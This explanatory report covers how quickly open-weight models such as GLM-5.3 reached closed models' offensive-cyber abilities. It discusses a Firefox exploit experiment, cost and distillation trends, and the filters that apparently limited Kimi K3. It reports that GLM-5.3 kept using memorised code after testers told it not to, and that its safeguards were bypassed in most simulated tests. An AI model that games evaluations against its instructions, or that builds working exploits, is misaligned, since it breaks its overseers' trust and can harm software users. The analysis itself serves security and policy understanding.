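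Anthropic's successor, Mythos 5, had been out since June and was well ahead on both tests, scoring 78.0% on ExploitBench and completing 181 tasks on ExploitGym. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat it, by 84.5% to 83.8%, on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws and show that they are real. That result is not very informative, because Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, with the leading models close to the maximum score.

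Governments have confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open models. On 17 September, CAISI described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that a free Chinese rival is dangerous and poorly safeguarded, which makes its own models look like the responsible choice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which has the same interest, published a warning about such open models three days after Z.ai's announcement. This interest is a good reason to discount the tone of these statements and to ask why Anthropic chose these particular tests. It is a weaker reason to doubt the count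 of 50 against 56, because Z.ai has no wish to help Anthropic and its ExploitBench score supports the same conclusion.

The result also came sooner than Anthropic had expected. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights just over three months later. The model's safeguards added little delay, since Fasano and colleagues got past them in most of their simulated tests.

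GLM-5.3 is openly released, but it has 320 billion parameters, eight times the limit for a single gaming card, so hacking at this level is not yet available from open models on consumer hardware. An attacker has to rent specialised hardware or use a hosting company.

### Did GLM-5.3 cheat?

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, and the results complicate the comparison. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a different test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had the model look for them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, GLM-5.3 used the original code, which it remembered from training and which can reveal the planted flaw when compared with the altered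 version.

This broke no rule in that test. But when Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A score for finding flaws in well-known software may therefore partly measure memory. Irregular has found that closed models also use remembered code, so it isn't clear that the problem makes the gap look smaller than it is. The problem matters less for the long scenarios, where remembering one program's source code doesn't get a model through a network.

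The patched flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym are also public, so a model released in August could have been trained on more material about them than one released in April. The best check is a test on flaws discovered after the model was trained.

### Six Firefox releases

Epoch AI ran such a test in the autumn. When the developers of an open-source program fix a flaw, the fix often appears in the public code days or weeks before users receive the update, a period security researchers call the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines whether GLM-5.3 could work out the flaw from the fix and attack the version people were still using.

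GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available on each release date. Each time, it built a web page that could read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page in Firefox. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. The repairs in these versions appeared after Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, so the model can't have memorised them.

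Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but this headline figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary testing and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over six releases, that is at least $17,000 each. Only someone who already had this set-up could attack a seventh release for about $1,000. The total spending is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that they imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources.

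The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same second flaw, which was not yet public. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder in future.

The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The failure does show that results for one browser don't automatically carry over to another. Still, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an openly available model repeatedly breaking Firefox, a current and widely used product. No benchmark score had established that an open model could do this.

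Both browsers now ship updates every week. That would have been quick when a skilled person took a long time to work out a flaw from its fix, but GLM-5.3 did it in less than two days.

### Why the lag depends on the task

The measurements so far give quite different lags:

| Ability | Open model | Closed model at that level | Lag to open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
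| Building exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4.7 months |
| Average progress in a long attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| First completed long scenario (Irregular) | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.2 | 7 to 8 months |

Long attacks come last mainly because errors accumulate. Suppose that a model gets through each step of The Last Ones with the same probability *q*, and that its first failure ends the run. The average number of steps it completes is then

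*q + q² + … + q³² = q(1 − q³²) / (1 − q)*

GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps requires a per-step success rate (*q*) of about 92%. Kimi K3's 17 steps require 96%, and the best closed models' 28.5 steps require just over 99%. These three would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but they would complete the full 32-step attack in about 8%, 25% and 80% of runs, respectively.

The actual figures were lower, at one run in ten for Kimi K3 and six or seven in ten for the best models, so the formula is too simple. Some steps are much harder than others, which is why GLM-5.2 could keep up with Opus 4.6 for ten steps and then get stuck. AISI can't tell from the runs whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. Irregular thinks the second matters more, and attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long periods than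 to knowledge of security.

GLM-5.3 fits this pattern. It roughly tied with Mythos Preview at building exploits, but it completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, so its average success rate was at most 23%. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs on the same benchmark, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. If both models were tested on the same scenarios, no open model had matched Mythos Preview at long attacks by the end of October, nearly seven months after its announcement.

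Exploit building is different because the last stage matters much more than the earlier ones. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored more than half as high as Mythos Preview when partial credit counted, but it completed no exploits. Measuring the lag by partial scores will therefore suggest steady progress, while an attacker who needs a complete exploit sees no improvement for months and then a sudden jump. Closed models made that jump in April and open models in August.

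Training probably helped open models catch up quickly here. Axios reported that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments. Exploit building suits this kind of practice because a program can immediately check the result. Long attacks are harder to practise because each attempt takes far more computing and the decision that caused a failure is harder to identify.

An index that mixes all these abilities will give a figure somewhere in between. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored where closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's hacking index. The size of the lag depends on the date from which those months are counted. Epoch AI's newsletter of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), compares GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If that means 6 to 7 months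 before the newsletter, the comparison is with models from late March to late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and the lag to GLM-5.3's release in August would be only four to five months. If it means 6 to 7 months before GLM-5.3's release, the comparison is with the weaker closed models of February. The first reading fits better with Anthropic's near-tie, and the second with the result on ExploitGym.

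### Whether testers underestimate open models

AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do at their best, because AISI made no special effort to improve their performance. An attacker with a copy of the weights can make that effort, for example by fine-tuning the model on security work or writing better software around it.

The amount of computing that testers allow can change a result substantially. The research group Lyptus measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's figure rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens. Open models presumably benefit from a higher limit too, so the gap between open and closed models doesn't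 necessarily change. AISI found the same matches between open and closed models when it raised the limit for its narrow tasks to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks in its collection. Lyptus put GLM-5, an earlier open model, 5.7 months behind, which is close to AISI's range.

The larger distortion comes from giving every model the same number of tokens when their prices differ so much. The $85 that pays for one run with Opus 4.5 would pay for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent runs is

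*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten. At that rate, ten more runs would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 would give 90%. Repeated attempts are less useful against a real company, which may notice the first failure and fix the flaw. They are most useful for work an attacker can do in private, such as building an exploit against their own copy of a browser. This is another reason to expect a shorter effective lag for exploits than for long attacks.

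By contrast, benchmark tuning and unreleased closed models make open models look better than they are. It is hard to say which errors are larger overall. The Firefox experiment suggests that under-testing is a serious problem for exploit building, because Epoch AI got far more out of GLM-5.3 than a standard benchmark run would have revealed. But this took a team of researchers and over $100,000, and the same effort achieved nothing against Chrome.

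GLM-5.3 may no longer be the best open model for this work. In October, Ament and colleagues noted that Moonshot's early figures suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* That figure measures the gap in general ability, which for GLM-5.2 was a poor guide to the gap in hacking.

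## Why the same capability gets cheaper

Different people usually pay to train a model and to run it. Training happens once, and its cost limits how many organisations can build a model with a given capability. Running the model costs money every time, and that cost limits who can use the capability once the weights are public. Epoch AI spent about $1,000 on computing for each successful Firefox attack, on top of its preparation, but paid nothing towards training GLM-5.3.

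Both costs are falling fast, but training cost is not falling nearly fast enough to explain why open models now match closed ones within four to seven months.

### Training to a fixed level

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that labelled a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two conversions:

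*dollars → operations → performance*

Better chips give more operations per dollar, and better algorithms give more performance per operation.

Chips improve more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

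The standard historical estimate for algorithms comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of this kind:

*loss = A / N^α + B / D^β*

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, *N* is the model's number of parameters and *D* is the amount of text it learned from. Ho and colleagues modelled each parameter and each word as counting for more every year, and found the growth rate that best fitted the data. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Larger computing budgets contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

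Their data end before reasoning models and cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, later studied a question closer to diffusion, which is how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a given score shrinks after some model has first reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that it shrinks 16-fold per year based on the median and about 60-fold based on a weighted average. The second figure means that it halves every two months.

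Those numbers are uncertain. The yearly fall was twofold at one score level and 30,000-fold at another, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as evidence that the method is unreliable. Newer models are also more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, which makes the fall look steeper. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

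In February 2026 Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 estimate, put the rate at about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The central figure means a halving time of 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the older method assumes all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any moment, which is plainly false and could bias the result in either direction.

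### Who gets the savings

These estimates treat efficiency gains as equal for every developer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and found that together these inventions reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten. Including other researchers' estimates for inventions they had not tested, the total was still less than a factor of 100. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a factor of 22,000 over the same years.

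Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale, because some inventions save a larger share of the computing in larger training runs. Their main example is the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Their transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than their LSTM to reach an easy level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended the curves to 2023 budgets, the transformer needed 352 times less. A better balance between model size and training text reduced the computing by a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements by a factor of 2.6. Together, these reduced it about 3,400 times for a developer with a frontier budget. For a developer with a tiny budget, the reduction over the same 11 years was less than 100 times, which means the computing needed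 took at least 20 months to halve.

The extrapolation to frontier models is the weak point. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the frontier figures assume that the same trend continues over several more orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the real gain comes from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

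Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested combinations of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, again with small models. Better text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, which halves the computing needed every 18 months. Two rather different experiments therefore suggest that the efficiency of small training runs improves slowly. But neither covers the later stages of training or the use of text written by stronger models, where a small developer may save the most.

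### From cost to delay

Suppose the first developer spends *C* on a capability and an imitator can afford *B*. If the cost halves every *h* months, it has fallen to *C* × 2^(−*T*/*h*) after *T* months. The imitator can afford the capability when this equals *B*, so

*T = h × log2(C/B)*

If *h* is eight months, a fall from $50 million to $500,000 takes 8 × log2(100), or about 53 months. In four months, the cost falls only by a factor of 1.4, from $50 million to about $35 million.

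| Estimate | Halving time | Hundredfold fall takes | Fall in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 18.4 months | 122 months | 1.2 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 11.2 months | 74 months | 1.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | 53 months | 1.4 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 3.6 months | 24 months | 2.2 times |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2 months | 13 months | 4 times |

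The table leaves out cheaper chips, which add a factor of only 1.14 in four months.

The formula works fairly well for GPT-3. Cottier estimated that the whole project cost $49 million and Meta's imitation about $6 million. At eight months per halving, that difference should take 24 months to close, and Meta took 23. The match is partly luck, because Meta also saved money by not repeating OpenAI's failed attempts.

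Training methods are not improving fast enough to explain how quickly developers have matched recent models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. A tenfold reduction in compute takes 27 months at Ho and colleagues' rate of one halving every eight months, and 12 months at Epoch AI's newer rate. R1 and its May 2025 update matched o1-preview in 4.3 to 8.5 months, depending on the test. That time also has to include the training run. If the run takes three months, a developer who matches a new model in four has only one month to benefit from better methods, which reduces the compute needed by 8% at Ho and colleagues' rate.

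Falling cost alone therefore can't produce a lag of a few months. To catch up that quickly, the imitator must either be nearly as rich as the leader or have a shortcut, such as knowing which approach worked or training on the stronger model's outputs. MIRI's two-month halving time doesn't contradict this, because its data include models that took such shortcuts.

A developer can also avoid the full price by training an existing model further. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model for GLM-5.3 and got every improvement from further training. The number of ExploitGym tasks completed within two hours rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai therefore approached Mythos Preview at building exploits without paying for a new base model. In the formula, *C* should then be the cost of the further training alone, which is much lower than the cost of training from scratch. Other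 developers could start from the same model, since GLM-5.2's weights are public under a permissive licence.

### The price of running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price per token they could find. On tests of science, mathematics and programming, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host and so have to sell near cost, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

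This figure is similar to Ho and colleagues' threefold a year, but it doesn't necessarily confirm it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this figure is about running models and theirs is about training them, and the two rates could easily have differed.

The cost also fell unevenly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the average trend held for hacking, the computing cost of one Firefox attack would fall from $1,000 to between $100 and $200 in a year. That is a guess, because exam questions are short and an attack can take many hours of continuous work.

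Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as developers build larger models that reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on the puzzle test ARC-AGI. A new capability therefore tends to be expensive at first but quickly become cheap, so a would-be attacker who can't afford it at launch may have to wait only a year.

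### Fitting a model into less memory

Whether a model runs at home depends mostly on memory. Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which can take 65,536 different values. Quantisation rounds the parameters to fewer bits. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, but the software stores a separate scale for each small group of parameters, so the rounding does less damage than one might expect. The memory needed for the weights is

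*gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8*

A model with 40 billion parameters needs 80 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 20 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the gaming card in Epoch AI's consumer test, has 32 GB, so the 4-bit version fits and leaves some room for the text being processed. A model with 300 billion parameters needs 150 GB even at 4 bits, far more than the card has.

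The other way onto a gaming card is a smaller model. Developers can distil a large model by training a small one on its outputs, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published several such versions of R1 alongside the original. Epoch AI lists the scores of some of them on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would give 25%:

| Version | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 71.5% |
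| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 0.8 GB | 33.8% |

The version with 32 billion parameters lost less than ten points and fits on one graphics card. The loss is greater on questions that require knowledge of many facts, and Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep all of the teacher's abilities.

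Small models have improved a great deal without being trained to copy one particular larger model. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, although OpenAI has never confirmed its size. A year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4, Google released Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, about one sixty-seventh as many. Gemma 2 scored slightly higher than that version on GPQA-Diamond and in LMArena's public votes.

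Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes them cheaper to run without making them smaller. Most of the network is split into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. GLM-5.3 has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight for each token, plus one that every token passes through. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al.) found that mixture-of-experts models often gave the best value among open models at medium and high cost, while ordinary designs did better at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models in the sample were often newer, so the design may not explain all of their advantage.

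### GLM-5.3 and the gaming card

Published figures for GLM-5.3's size conflict. The 320 billion parameters given for it earlier are the size of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Vultr, a cloud company, lists separately. The full model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis counted 753 billion parameters in GLM-5.2's published files. Z.ai usually gives 744 billion for this family of models, but the gap of about 1% makes no practical difference here.

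At 4 bits per parameter, the full model's weights take up 377 GB, the memory of nearly 12 top gaming cards. They would fit on one card only if each parameter took up about a third of a bit. The Flash version needs 160 GB, which would completely fill five cards.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, which is about as many as a gaming card can hold. But all 753 billion have to be stored, because the next token may need different experts. Software can keep most of them in a computer's ordinary memory, but this makes answers much slower, and few gaming computers have 377 GB of memory.

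Hacking at GLM-5.3's level will therefore reach the consumer-grade stage only when a much smaller model has similar skill. Epoch AI puts the lag between frontier models and those that run on a single gaming graphics card at 6 to 12 months, which would place a small equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. The later end is more likely, because small models are often tuned for the tests used to measure that lag, which can make it look shorter than it is.

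### Wider access and a lasting lead

Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the access effect to bring each capability to companies with moderate budgets and eventually to individuals. They also expect the largest developers to keep reaching new capabilities first because of the performance effect.

If budgets never changed, a follower would always be *h* × log2(*C*/*B*) months behind, but the leaders have been spending more. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At the recent rate of chip improvement, that means spending about 3.4 times as much each year. At Ho and colleagues' rate, with cheaper chips included, the cost of a fixed capability halves every 5.8 months, so a follower with a constant budget would fall another ten months behind every year.

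The prediction that the leaders arrive first has held up. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, as measured by its capabilities index. They also have most of the money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

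Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14, so the followers have not fallen a further ten months behind each year. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did and narrow the gap. Even insiders can misjudge the pace. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important general benchmarks. K3 still fell short at exploits, but GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit tests after 4.7 months.

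Pilz, Heim and Brown mainly describe access widening as more and more people become able to train a capable model themselves. They treat the publication of weights as a way around the cost barrier, but in 2025 and 2026 it became the main route to access. Few organisations could train GLM-5.3 today, while thousands can afford to rent the hardware to run it, so one company's decision to publish the weights widened access more than several years of falling training costs would have.

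The leader's remaining advantage matters less when performance above a certain level adds little. Once a cloned voice is good enough to convince a victim's relatives, a better clone adds little to the fraud, so when a follower reaches that level, the leader's newer model offers no further protection. Hacking depends more on how the attackers' model compares with the defenders'. Defenders with a stronger model can find and fix flaws before attackers with a weaker one find them, so a lead of a few months still helps if the fixes reach users in time.

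## Who releases the open versions, and why

Rebuilding the leading developer's method or training on its model's outputs can help a poorer developer catch up, but the capability becomes open only if somebody publishes or steals the weights.

### Rebuilding a known method

Outsiders can often copy a system from a description of it. Jemine's copy of Google's voice-cloning system appeared twelve months after Google's paper. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its first results, even though DeepMind had made little information public. DeepMind published its own code about a month later, so the academics' work saved only about a month, unless the competition made DeepMind publish sooner.

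Sometimes knowing that a capability is possible is enough for other laboratories to reproduce it. Within months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories had built their own, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners attempted after one had succeeded.

The followers still have to find out what works. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. The leaders can also read the followers' papers, so the exchange of ideas doesn't give the poorer followers much of an advantage.

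### A rival that wants to publish

OpenAI has never published o1's weights, so people who wanted an open equivalent had to wait for a competitor. DeepSeek released one, R1, 4.3 months after o1-preview by the most favourable comparison. Alibaba was next, about six weeks later, with QwQ-32B, which it described as comparable to R1. DeepSeek's release may have shortened the wait by more than six weeks, because Alibaba's researchers could read DeepSeek's paper on R1, and because other companies changed their plans after seeing R1 succeed. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it opened its ERNIE 4.5 model.

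In image generation, Stability AI did the same for Google's Imagen in three months.

### Leaks

A leak can reduce the wait for an open version to days. In early October 2022 the subscription service NovelAI launched an image generator for anime-style drawings, and within a week intruders had stolen its code and weights and put them online. NovelAI had built the model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists were already doing similar work with Stable Diffusion, so the theft probably saved them months at most.

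Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, a week after Meta had offered it to approved researchers. By June, other researchers had trained OpenLLaMA, an openly licensed imitation of the smaller versions, and in July Meta published Llama 2. The leak therefore made a model of this kind openly available three to five months sooner. Meta had already sent the files to many people outside the company, so any one of them could leak the model without a break-in.

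### What distillation copies

In the original form of distillation, the developer has both models and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 25%, the student learns both numbers. The quantity to minimise at each position is

*− Σ (teacher's probability of token k) × log(student's probability of token k)*

Customers of a closed model usually see only the text that it produces. An imitator therefore trains the student on the one token that the teacher actually chose:

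*− log(student's probability of the chosen token)*

Over many samples, the two give the same result on average, because the teacher chooses "cat" about 70% of the time. But the imitator needs far more text to learn the same amount. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this version, although nearly everybody uses it.

The student acquires the teacher's way of answering, including its reasoning where the teacher writes that out, but not the teacher's weights, architecture or training methods. It learns little about subjects the imitator never asked about or the teacher refused to discuss. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. An imitator still has to build and pay for that.

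Distilled models score closest to the models they were distilled from on easier tests. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 84% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97%. On the harder AIME problems, it scored 29%, compared with R1's 80%.

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis estimates how much computing a developer saves through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo 3 had other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. The analysis concludes that distillation probably reduces the computing needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not by enough to close the tenfold gap between the poorer laboratories and the leaders. Savings on one narrow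 ability can be much larger.

A saving in computing can be converted roughly into time. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threefold saving is equivalent to about 13 months of waiting for better methods. If it halves every 3.6 months, the saving is equivalent to about six months. Either figure would explain much of how open models have caught up so quickly, but only if their developers relied on distillation.

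### What the American companies allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of coding and of using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which provides a score for reinforcement learning.

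The three cases differ greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length per exchange, Moonshot would have obtained 26 billion and DeepSeek just over one billion. Distilling R1 into a smaller model takes around four billion tokens. The traffic Anthropic detected could have helped MiniMax and Moonshot a great deal, but it probably explains little of DeepSeek's progress, though DeepSeek may have had other sources.

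OpenAI made its own accusation on 12 February, in a memo to the US House committee on China. It wrote that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and had begun to disguise its methods, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. Their joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. But the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

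The collection probably happened. Anthropic reports that it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Claims this specific would be embarrassing to get wrong, though outsiders can't check the account records. Anthropic has more reason to exaggerate how much the collection helped. It argues that Chinese progress depends in significant part on American models and that this strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, a policy that also handicaps its competitors.

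### What the accused companies reply

None of the three companies had answered Anthropic's accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. DeepSeek had already published a paper that described using external data to improve R1. Yusuf Mahmood cited that paper in written testimony to the House committee in April and treats R1 as the product of a distillation attack, but admitting the use of external data is a much weaker admission than saying it deliberately harvested a rival's outputs.

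Moonshot's Kimi K3 has provoked the most argument. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the charge and said its AI companies had made their progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

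Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied with a joke. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes him as saying that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling and training a frontier model in 15 days. Fable 5 first came out in early June, about five weeks before K3, so Moonshot had more time than he implied. Five weeks is still far too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it could be enough to add Fable's outputs to the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used the older Claude outputs that Anthropic complained about in February.

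Independent researchers were mostly unconvinced by Kratsios. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they cited a lack of evidence and, in some cases, K3's own technical innovations. Lambert wrote in *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* (Interconnects) that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

### Did filters keep exploits out of Kimi K3?

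K3 rivals the best closed models on many general tests but is much weaker at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, could explain this. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's outputs would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very few exploits, and a model trained on them would learn to program but not to build exploits. If distillation is the explanation, safeguards on a closed model would also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities to open ones.

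Nobody has tested this hypothesis, and a simpler explanation is that Moonshot may not have trained K3 much on security work. Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 on it, rewarding the model for finding flaws, and its score for building exploits more than doubled. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai hadn't been aiming for that increase. The US agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, so a developer that learns from filtered outputs can evidently use its own training to make up for what the filters remove. K3 also did better in the simulated attack on a company network than at building exploits, although filters should have removed examples of both. That weakens the hypothesis only slightly, because an attack on a network relies more on general skill with software tools.

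To test the hypothesis directly, researchers could train one copy of a base model on a teacher's unfiltered outputs and another copy on filtered ones, then compare the exploits each could build. Only the teacher's owner could easily run this test. Even if the hypothesis is right for K3, the protection was brief, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later.

### What the suppliers get out of it

Training a model costs a lot, and a company that publishes the weights lets its competitors sell access to the model. Companies' reasons for publishing anyway must be inferred largely from how they make money.

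Z.ai sells API access and coding subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month. Publishing the weights advertises both. In tests by Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and scored 60 points, while Claude Opus 5 cost $2.34 and scored 63. Many customers will accept the lower score for the lower price. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that using frontier AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods".

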